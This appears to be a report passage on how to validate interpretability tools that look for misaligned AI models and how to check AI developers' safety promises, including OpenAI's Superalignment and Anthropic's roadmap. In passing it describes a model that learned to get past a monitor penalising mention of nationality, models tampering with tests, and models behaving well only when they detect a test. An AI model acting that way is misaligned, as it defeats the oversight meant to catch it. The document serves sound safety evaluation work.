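If 60% of real flaws resemble the ones planted to test an interpretability tool, and the tool catches 95% of those but only 30% of the rest, it catches 69% of real flaws overall. Testing it on more planted flaws of the same kinds would make the 95% estimate more precise but would not reveal the overall rate.

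### What a clean scan means

A reviewer can now work out how much a clean result should reassure anyone. Let *m* be the chance, before the scan, that the model is misaligned, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate. After a clean scan, the chance of misalignment is

*m*(1 − *d*) / [*m*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *m*)(1 − *f*)]

If a tool with a 5% false alarm rate tests 1,000 models, 200 of them misaligned, it clears 760 of the 800 aligned models. If it detects 90% of the misaligned models, it also clears the other 20, so 2.6% of the 780 cleared models are misaligned. If it detects 37%, it clears 126 misaligned models, and 14% of the 886 cleared models are misaligned.

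| Detection rate | Chance of misalignment after a clean scan |
|---|---|
| No scan | 20% |
| 37% | 14% |
| 90% | 2.6% |
| 99% | 0.3% |

The 37% is a cautious lower bound based on three successes, and the true detection rate may well be higher. But a developer that quotes 2.6% after catching three out of three is assuming a detection rate it hasn't shown.

Barez and colleagues also recommend that researchers report exactly what they examined. For example, researchers could say that they found no deception circuit among the parts with the top 10% of attribution scores, rather than make the much broader claim that no deception circuit exists. They also warn against concluding that a model is safer because a safety team checked the 1,000 features most relevant to malice, since a feature with a harmless description can still contribute to deception.

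The chance that an alarm is correct also depends on how common misalignment is. In the example with a 90% detection rate, 180 of the 220 flagged models (82%) are misaligned. If only 1% of models were misaligned, the same tool would flag about 9 misaligned models and 50 aligned ones in every 1,000, so about five in six alarms would be false. A company facing months of delay could then reasonably argue for ignoring an alarm.

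### Flaws that nobody planted

Testing a tool on naturally arising flaws avoids some of the doubts about planted ones, provided that someone can confirm the flaws by another method. Such confirmation is very hard for strategic deception, the flaw that worries safety planners most. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. The paper defines this as a model systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something.

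They compare AI systems with animals. An opossum that plays dead misleads a predator by instinct, while a poker player bluffs because of what the other player will believe. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum, so a detector that catches it might still miss a bluff. A perfect bluff detector might correctly ignore this model, and testing it on the planted flaw could then make a good tool look bad.

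Realistic cases can be just as ambiguous. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, rewarding it for favouring certain nationalities while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which got past the monitor. The model might have been hiding its reasons, or it might have acquired a habit. Smith and colleagues guess that it was a habit, but say it would take further investigation to tell.

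A model whose written reasoning includes a plan to deceive is easy to label as deceptive. But a detector validated only on such cases might be detecting language about deceit, and could fail on a model that deceives without writing anything down. Behaviour in real use is harder to label because it has many more possible explanations, and current models may not engage in strategic deception there at all.

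So nobody can yet complete this step for strategic deception. It is more feasible for flaws that leave a record. If a tool flags a model for tampering with tests to make its code pass, an engineer can check the logs. Smith and colleagues consider such concrete targets useful and possibly far more tractable. Success in this case would support relying on the tool to detect test tampering, but not to detect hidden aims.

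Developers also have to count the flaws the tool misses. One way is to scan every model and seal the results before anyone investigates the model. If audits and incident reports confirm 30 flaws over the next year, and the tool had flagged 12 of them, its detection rate on natural flaws is 40%. That rate may not hold for flaws that other methods miss, which are the ones the tool is mainly meant to catch.

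### Letting outsiders build the cases

In the 1970s, researchers teaching sign language to apes reported remarkable successes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the right signs, and funding for the field collapsed. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) use this history to criticise research on whether AI models scheme. They think this research relies too much on anecdotes and has too few control conditions.

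Their criticism of evidence that models misbehave can also apply to evidence that a tool works. An auditor who knows what is wrong with a model will find a relevant feature more convincing, and may stop looking after finding one. Similar remedies would help, such as hiding the flaw from auditors, including sound models as controls, and reporting every attempt, not only the impressive ones.

Outsiders should therefore build the cases, keep them secret and count the results. They should replace cases once the developer has seen the answers. Otherwise the developer can tune its tool to those cases, and the measured miss rate will fall even if the tool gets no better at finding new flaws.

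A developer and an informed outsider can disagree about whether safety evidence is good enough, as one dispute outside interpretability shows. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR, which had also seen non-public material, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic also says it has done only limited red-teaming of its alignment arguments and would need to do more to call it thorough.

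### Working on a frontier model, before release

A tool can do well on a 70-billion-parameter model but be too slow for the model the developer wants to release. According to Barez and colleagues, training one kind of readable replacement for a model with only 9 billion parameters can take thousands of hours on specialised chips, and they call scaling this to frontier models intractable for now. Probes need far less computing but explain less.

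Even interpretability methods that work may not produce results before a model is released. In its safety roadmap, Anthropic expressed high confidence in meeting the other parts of its alignment goal but only moderate confidence in the interpretability parts. It warned that applying interpretability to new frontier models might take until after their initial release. A scan that finishes a month after release can't support the decision to release, though it can still lead to a withdrawal.

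Other fields have formal ways to distinguish a promising prototype from a finished product. NASA devised a nine-point scale of technology readiness levels, which the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) uses when it audits federal programmes for Congress. At level 4, components work together in a laboratory. At level 6, a prototype works in a realistic environment, and at level 7, it works in the environment where people will use it. GAO has long recommended that the Defense Department bring critical technologies to level 7 before it commits to developing a full product.

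By rough analogy, a tool that finds planted flaws in small models is at about level 4, and one that works on a frontier model during a real release process is at about level 7. The scale is useful because it makes a large commitment depend on a demonstration in the right setting. But it shows only where a technology has worked, not how often it fails. It also wasn't designed for components that might learn to evade the test.

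### Making the result count

Smith and colleagues think costly steps such as pausing deployment require evidence that the detector provides a real signal, especially when the model's behaviour gives no clear evidence of its own. Requiring a company to act on a detector's results should therefore be the last milestone. If a rule forces a company to act on a tool with unknown error rates, the company will probably change the rule the first time an alarm is expensive to act on.

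A developer can set proportionate consequences for each result. One alarm might delay the release while a second team investigates, and a confirmed alarm might cancel it. If the tool failed its validation, the developer would have to remove it from the safety case and check whether the remaining evidence was enough. A clean scan alone should never be sufficient to release a model.

Somebody also has to be responsible for the decision. Feakins and colleagues explain that in safety engineering, a named risk owner decides whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. If nobody has that job, a milestone may fail without anyone deciding how to respond.

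### Relying on a tool provisionally

Some developers will want to use a tool before it has completed every step, and medicine has a procedure for similar cases. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious condition based on a surrogate measure, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, and the FDA can withdraw the approval if the drug fails that trial.

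A reading from inside a model is a surrogate in much the same sense, since it matters only if it predicts what the model will do. A developer could provisionally rely on a tool that has passed a small outside test while limiting who can use the model and running a larger test.

The FDA's experience also shows how such an arrangement can fail. It approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A large confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023. At the end of 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require that a drug's confirmatory trial be under way before it grants approval. A developer could copy that condition and also make provisional reliance end automatically on a fixed date unless the larger test has succeeded, so that the developer would bear the consequences of any delay.

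The analogy is weaker on who benefits. Patients with a serious illness accept an uncertain drug because they may have nothing better. With a frontier model, much of the benefit of early release goes to the developer and its customers, while a catastrophe could harm people who never agreed to the risk.

### Why validation should expire

A validated tool can stop working without anyone noticing. Barez and colleagues point out that a steering vector can lose its effect without raising an error, and that a monitor built on features may miss dangerous activity if those features no longer track the right concepts on new kinds of input.

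The number of alarms may not reveal the failure either. In a million sessions of which 100 are dangerous, a monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false alarm rate raises about 10,089 alarms. If it stops detecting dangerous sessions altogether, it still raises about 9,999, a fall of less than 1%. To notice the failure, a developer would have to insert known test cases into the monitored traffic and keep counting how many the monitor catches.

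Changes other than retraining can also invalidate the earlier measurements. New uses bring unfamiliar inputs, and a more capable model may represent information in ways that are hard to analyze. The tests can also go out of date. Smith and colleagues caution that a deception test designed for one model may not suit another, because the second model may behave differently in the same scenario.

In the earlier example, if the tool's detection rate falls from 90% to 50% after an update, the chance of misalignment after a clean scan rises from 2.6% to 12%. A safety case that still uses the old figure would understate the risk by a factor of more than four.

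Validation should therefore lapse whenever the developer changes the weights or gives the model substantially longer tasks or wider access, and after a fixed period even if none of these change. The developer can renew it by testing on a fresh set of hidden cases. Full renewal after every small update may be impractical, so the rule could allow a shorter test for minor changes, as long as the safety case uses the lower detection rate that a shorter test can support.

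### A model milestone

Developers can set milestones that people can check. Anthropic's test for its internal jailbreak-finding method was whether the findings were more substantial in aggregate than those from its public bug bounty. Anthropic reports that the method equalled or beat the best human entry in all 24 combinations of eight bounty questions and three classifier generations. Readers can see what Anthropic compared and how the method scored, but Anthropic judged the overall result itself, and the test required no action if the method failed.

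For a tool that looks for hidden aims, a complete milestone might read as follows. The figures are illustrative.

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Test | An outside laboratory makes 92 versions of our next frontier model. It plants a different concealed sabotage flaw in 46 of them, using at least four training methods, and gives the other 46 harmless extra training. Our auditors scan all 92 in random order, without knowing how many are flawed. |
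| Threshold | The auditors miss at most one flawed version and flag at most one sound one. |
| Date | 30 June 2027, and in any case before the model's release or its wide use inside the company. |
| Judge | The outside laboratory counts the results and publishes them, including every miss, whether or not we pass. |
| Consequence of failure | If the tool fails, or the test hasn't taken place by the deadline, we don't release the model or allow its wide internal use. Our chief executive signs the decision. A pass lapses after six months, or earlier if we change the model's weights. |

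A pass would show, with 95% confidence for each rate, that the detection rate is above 90% and the false alarm rate is below 10%. A clean scan would then lower a model's chance of misalignment from a prior of 20% to about 2.7%, if real flaws resemble the planted ones. The safety case would have to state that condition and list the kinds of flaw the laboratory planted.

The threshold is strict. A tool that correctly classifies 99% of both flawed and sound versions would pass about 85% of the time, but one that correctly classifies 95% would pass only about 10%. Some developers will say this blocks useful tools. They could propose a lower threshold, such as a detection rate above 80%, and accept that a clean scan would then be weaker evidence that a version is sound.

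Building 92 versions of a frontier model would also be expensive. Sheshadri and colleagues could afford 56 because they trained small add-ons to a much smaller model. A developer can use fewer than 92 if it publishes the lower detection rate that a smaller test supports.

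## Checking whether promises about interpretability were kept

A milestone is useful only if someone later compares it with what happened. The comparison takes some care with interpretability, because developers reword their goals, dissolve the teams pursuing them, and report progress in different terms than they started with.

### How to keep the record

1. Save the exact wording on the day it appears, preferably in a public web archive.
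2. Write down the due date, the test, who will judge the result, how confident the developer said it was, and what happens if it fails. Leave a blank wherever the developer gave no answer.
3. Split the promise into parts, since one goal can contain several.
4. When the date arrives, compare the result with the saved test and ignore any later restatement of it.
5. Record each part as met, missed, changed or withdrawn. If the developer hasn't published enough to tell, write "not reported".
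6. Go back to the developer's safety plan and check whether any claim in it relied on the promise.

If a developer withdraws a goal after its due date, the record should still show whether the developer met it on time, because the withdrawal alone doesn't show this.

How much control the developer had also matters. A company can decide how much computing power to give a team, but not whether the team makes a discovery. Missing a research goal may just mean that the problem was hard, and developers who admit to such failures deserve some credit. A company has less of an excuse for not spending what it said it would.

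### OpenAI's Superalignment programme

In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team led by Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team aimed to solve, within four years, the core technical challenges of getting AI systems that are much smarter than people to follow human intent. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and have it work on the harder problem of aligning superintelligence.

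To learn whether it could trust this automated researcher, the team proposed to automate the search for bad behaviour and, using interpretability, for "problematic internals". It would then deliberately train misaligned models and confirm that its methods caught the worst kinds of misalignment.

Interpretability was one check among several. On Daniel Filan's podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Leike said that interpretability was neither necessary nor sufficient for solving alignment, and that there was a good chance of solving it from behaviour alone. He didn't think interpretability had yet produced a "slam dunk" result on language models. He would have been impressed by a tool that revealed something new about a reward model (the model that scores another model's answers during training) as large as GPT-4.

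The programme's test for success was better than most because it required agreement from outside OpenAI. According to a footnote in the announcement, solving the problem included convincing the machine learning and safety community that the team had solved it, but OpenAI never said how to measure the community's opinion. Leike also told Filan that by mid-2025 the team should know which techniques to use, leaving mostly engineering, and that by mid-2026 it should have nearly finished the automated researcher, provided that models were capable enough. He said that if the team missed its goal, "we have to tell the public".

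In May 2024, before any of those dates had arrived, Sutskever left OpenAI and Leike resigned. The company disbanded the team of about 25 people that month and moved those who remained to other work.

#### The missing compute

OpenAI had also promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. In a Fortune report, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cited about six people familiar with the team who said that it never received close to that much and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for extra chips. The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn, but Leike had written publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute".

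One source told Kahn that the company had never given the team a clear way to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of it in the fourth. The team lasted a little over ten months. By then the team should have received about 17% of a year's worth of the secured compute on the first reading, about 4% on the second, and perhaps 1% on the third. If it had received 2%, it would have been far behind schedule on the first reading but slightly ahead on the third.

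The wording was also unclear about who would receive the compute. In the announcement, OpenAI dedicated it to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and called the new team its chief bet, but said that many teams would contribute. So OpenAI could argue that alignment work elsewhere in the company counts, and that it has until July 2027 to reach the total. That would be a less impressive promise than it first seemed. If the company's computing power has grown tenfold since 2023, a fifth of the 2023 amount is 2% of the current amount.

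On this evidence, OpenAI did not keep its promise of compute to the team. Nobody outside the company can say whether it will have kept the looser version of that promise by July 2027. The four-year research goal isn't due yet either, but OpenAI has disbanded the team that was supposed to meet it.

#### What OpenAI promises now

Altman and Brockman responded to Leike's resignation by setting out a different approach for OpenAI, which Kahn describes as putting much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theoretical ways to make later, more powerful ones safe. Their statement, as he quotes it, includes no new date or test for the old goal. OpenAI could fairly say it warned in 2023 that its research priorities would evolve. That is a good defence of a change in methods, but it doesn't explain how OpenAI handled its compute pledge.

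By 2026, OpenAI's safety promises were mostly about safety cases, containment and monitoring, none of which depends on a breakthrough in interpretability. Its nearest equivalent to the automated alignment researcher is a goal that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, announced. According to the news item *OpenAI Reveals Roadmap to 2028*, the company wants fully automated AI researchers that can complete large research projects, and aims to have them by March 2028.

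OpenAI's 2028 goal is a different goal from the one it set in 2023, not the same goal delayed by some months. The system promised in 2023 was a means of solving alignment, and the company planned to validate it partly by looking inside it. The 2028 goal is about what the system can do, and meeting it would make the old alignment problem more urgent.

### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic's roadmap is much easier to check because the company logs its changes and archives old goals. Anthropic's *Previous goals* includes two versions of the alignment goal, "Upholding Claude's Constitution", from 19 February and 10 July 2026. Both versions had a deadline of 1 October. The July revision only clarified when the public constitution had to match the one used in training, so the part about interpretability did not change.

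In that part, Anthropic said it would aim to use interpretability in a way that gives "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". In effect, interpretability would have to reveal something that black-box tests don't. Anthropic also said in advance that it was only moderately confident of succeeding.

On 19 October, 18 days after the deadline, Anthropic retired the whole goal. Splitting it into parts gives a mixed record.

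| Part of the goal | What Anthropic reported | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the public constitution up to date | It did so | Met |
| Check a representative sample of training data and rewards against the constitution | It ran the check, which found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and stopped running it routinely | Met at first, then withdrawn with a reason |
| Use interpretability in alignment assessments | Interpretability evidence appears in all recent system cards | Met |
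| Get meaningful signal from it beyond behavioural methods | Nothing either way | Not reported |
| Thoroughly red-team the alignment arguments | It did some of this, but less than it had intended | Missed |

Anthropic may well have met the fourth part. For instance, its steering experiments tested whether models behave well only because they recognise a test, which is hard to learn from behaviour alone. But Anthropic leaves the reader to make that argument, and AuditBench is a reason for doubt, since internal tools added little there to good black-box testing.

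The company could have settled the question with a short comparison. Suppose its auditors had examined 20 models with planted flaws and found 12 of the flaws using behavioural methods alone, but 15 when they spent the same effort on a mix of behavioural methods and interpretability. Readers could then have judged whether finding three more flaws was a meaningful gain. The comparison would have been worth publishing even if both approaches had found 12.

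#### A goal that Anthropic did test

Anthropic's jailbreak-finding goal, in the same archive, is a better example because it had a stated test, and the company closed the goal by reporting the result against that test. The automated system needed one or two days for work that had taken people weeks or months.

The published comparison still differs slightly from the goal as worded in February. The goal covered classifiers for chemical and biological weapons, but the comparison used only the biological ones. The goal also referred to the collective abilities of all participants, while the comparison was with the best single entry on each question. These gaps probably don't change the verdict, but readers wouldn't notice them from the October announcement alone. Anthropic plans to publish more details.

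Another roadmap goal involved a mock research environment with extreme security. In May, Anthropic moved the deadline for the goal's first phase from 15 May to 30 September, explaining that it was prioritizing other security work. It also logged the correction of a mistyped date. These entries show a real effort to make its progress checkable, which makes its silence about the interpretability test more noticeable.

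### Comparing the two promises

| | OpenAI's Superalignment | Anthropic's alignment goal |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence, with automated interpretability as one check | Use interpretability to add meaningful signal to behavioural methods |
| Due date | July 2027 | 1 October 2026 |
| Measurability | Compute was measurable, but there was no agreed way to count it | A comparison with and without interpretability would work, but there was no pass mark |
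| Judge | The machine learning and safety community for the research goal; nobody named for the compute | Anthropic |
| Consequence of failure | Telling the public, according to Leike | A public update, with no effect on any release |
| Result so far | Team disbanded; compute reportedly not delivered | Goal retired; added signal not reported |

OpenAI promised far more, so comparing the two companies only by how much they achieved would be unfair. OpenAI also chose a better judge. But Anthropic's record is much more useful to outsiders, who can reconstruct it from public pages in an hour. They learned what happened to OpenAI's compute only through resignations and anonymous sources.

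Neither promise would have stopped a model, so neither made a gate more likely to hold.

Readers could also use Anthropic's stated confidence levels to check, over several years, whether the company meets roughly as many of its moderate-confidence goals as the phrase implies. This works only if readers also know whether the retired goals were met. Suppose a developer sets ten such goals, meets five, misses one, and retires four without saying how they turned out. Leaving out those four gives a success rate of 83%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 90%.

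### Warning signs

The first warning sign is that a developer promised a result but reports only activity, as in Anthropic's line about its system cards. This leaves readers as uninformed as patients would be if a hospital reported how many scans it had performed, but not whether the scans found any disease that doctors would otherwise have missed.

A test can also disappear from a developer's later documents. Anthropic's phrase about added signal is still in the archive, but the October update doesn't mention it. A developer may have a good reason to drop a test, such as finding that it measured the wrong thing, and can state that reason. Anthropic did so for its check on training data, explaining that the check had found nothing new.

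Deadlines deserve the same attention. A delay with a stated reason, like the security project's, is normal. It is worse when a deadline passes without comment or becomes as open-ended as "when necessary" in the nuclear waste forecast. Even a fixed date doesn't help much if the goal is too vague, as with Anthropic's aim of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

Finally, the developer's confidence may stay the same after the tool fails to arrive. If the safety plan depended on the tool, the risk estimate should rise or other safeguards should become stricter. Otherwise, there may be nothing to revise. Anthropic's roadmap still includes a February statement that its alignment assessments and monitoring are sufficient to argue that the risk of catastrophic sabotage is very low. The company has since raised that rating to low, so the roadmap is out of date. Retiring the interpretability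 goal did not require a change to the rating, however, because interpretability had only a small part in it.

None of these signs proves bad faith, but a reader who notices one can ask for the missing result, and a developer with a good answer can easily supply it.

### Who could do the checking

Much of the procedure requires only saving a web page and setting a reminder for the due date, which anyone can do. Checking is harder when the evidence is inside the company.

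Anthropic gives the unredacted roadmap to all its full-time staff, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so they would know if the redacted text had a stricter test than the public version. But employees may have reasons to keep quiet. Kahn reports that people leaving OpenAI had to sign agreements that let the company take back their vested equity if they criticised it. Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced this and was changing the agreements. If the public relies on leaks, it will often learn about a broken promise late or not at all.

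Leike told Filan that his own team wasn't well placed to audit OpenAI because it wasn't independent of the company. He said people easily convince themselves of things they have an incentive to believe, so someone else should check whether the team had succeeded.

#### The pledge to let evaluators in

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to embed outside evaluators inside their companies. Altman promised them "employee-like access". Evaluators soon proposed their own terms. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, called for evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company, and no payment that depends on what they find. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that evaluators set out to verify or falsify specific safety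 claims by developers. This approach would suit research promises well, because a saved promise with a date and a test is already a claim that someone can falsify.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the negotiations who said that in early October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, partly because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied wanting the right to approve the full text of reports.

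On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have office space, company hardware, and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and that Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and its practices. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

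METR still cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Not having the architecture could make it harder for METR to repeat interpretability experiments itself, though it might still be able to check what Anthropic's researchers found and when.

Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic has three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest need its approval to publish. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* also points out that Accenture, the first evaluator Anthropic named, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation work. This is hard to reconcile with the open letter's condition about other commercial business.

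#### OpenAI's narrower version

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations:

- Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls. In Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it says that six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months and that it can publicly explain the limits of its work.
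- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning so far, and plans a separate test of the company's monitors.
- Transluce will review OpenAI's internal alignment tests in a six-week pilot, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- Goodfire will use interpretability to monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that it will also publish what it learns.

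Critics compared these terms with Altman's words. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. The NPR report, carried by Boise State Public Radio as *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), also quotes Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, who called the September pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

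Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme and the choice of organisations but concluded that it didn't meet Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI had presented the programme as fulfilling a White House accord signed later in September, without mentioning the pledge. Under the procedure above, this counts as comparing the programme with a later restatement. He also thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work. That seems right. The work may still be valuable, but a contractor that helps OpenAI's researchers improve their training isn't well placed to judge whether interpretability has delivered what the company hoped for in 2023.

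OpenAI set no deadline for its pledge, so it hasn't missed one. As of late November 2026, it is fair to say that Anthropic has largely met its pledge for one evaluator, and that OpenAI has so far delivered something narrower than it promised.

None of OpenAI's four assignments, as the company describes them, is to check old promises. METR is in a better position to check Anthropic's promises. It has already published outside reviews of several parts of Anthropic's risk reports, including the August section on misalignment. With its new access, METR could ask what interpretability had added to the alignment assessments by 1 October and publish the answer, even if the answer is that nobody measured it.

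Some of Anthropic's newer goals will be easy to check. It has promised a policy proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments can support embedded evaluators, including who funds them and how to protect their independence. By 15 January 2027 it will either publish proposals on the pace of AI development or explain why it decided not to. When the company sets its next alignment goal, it could make progress on interpretability just as easy to check by promising to publish, on a fixed date, how many flaws its auditors found with interpretability tools and how many without.
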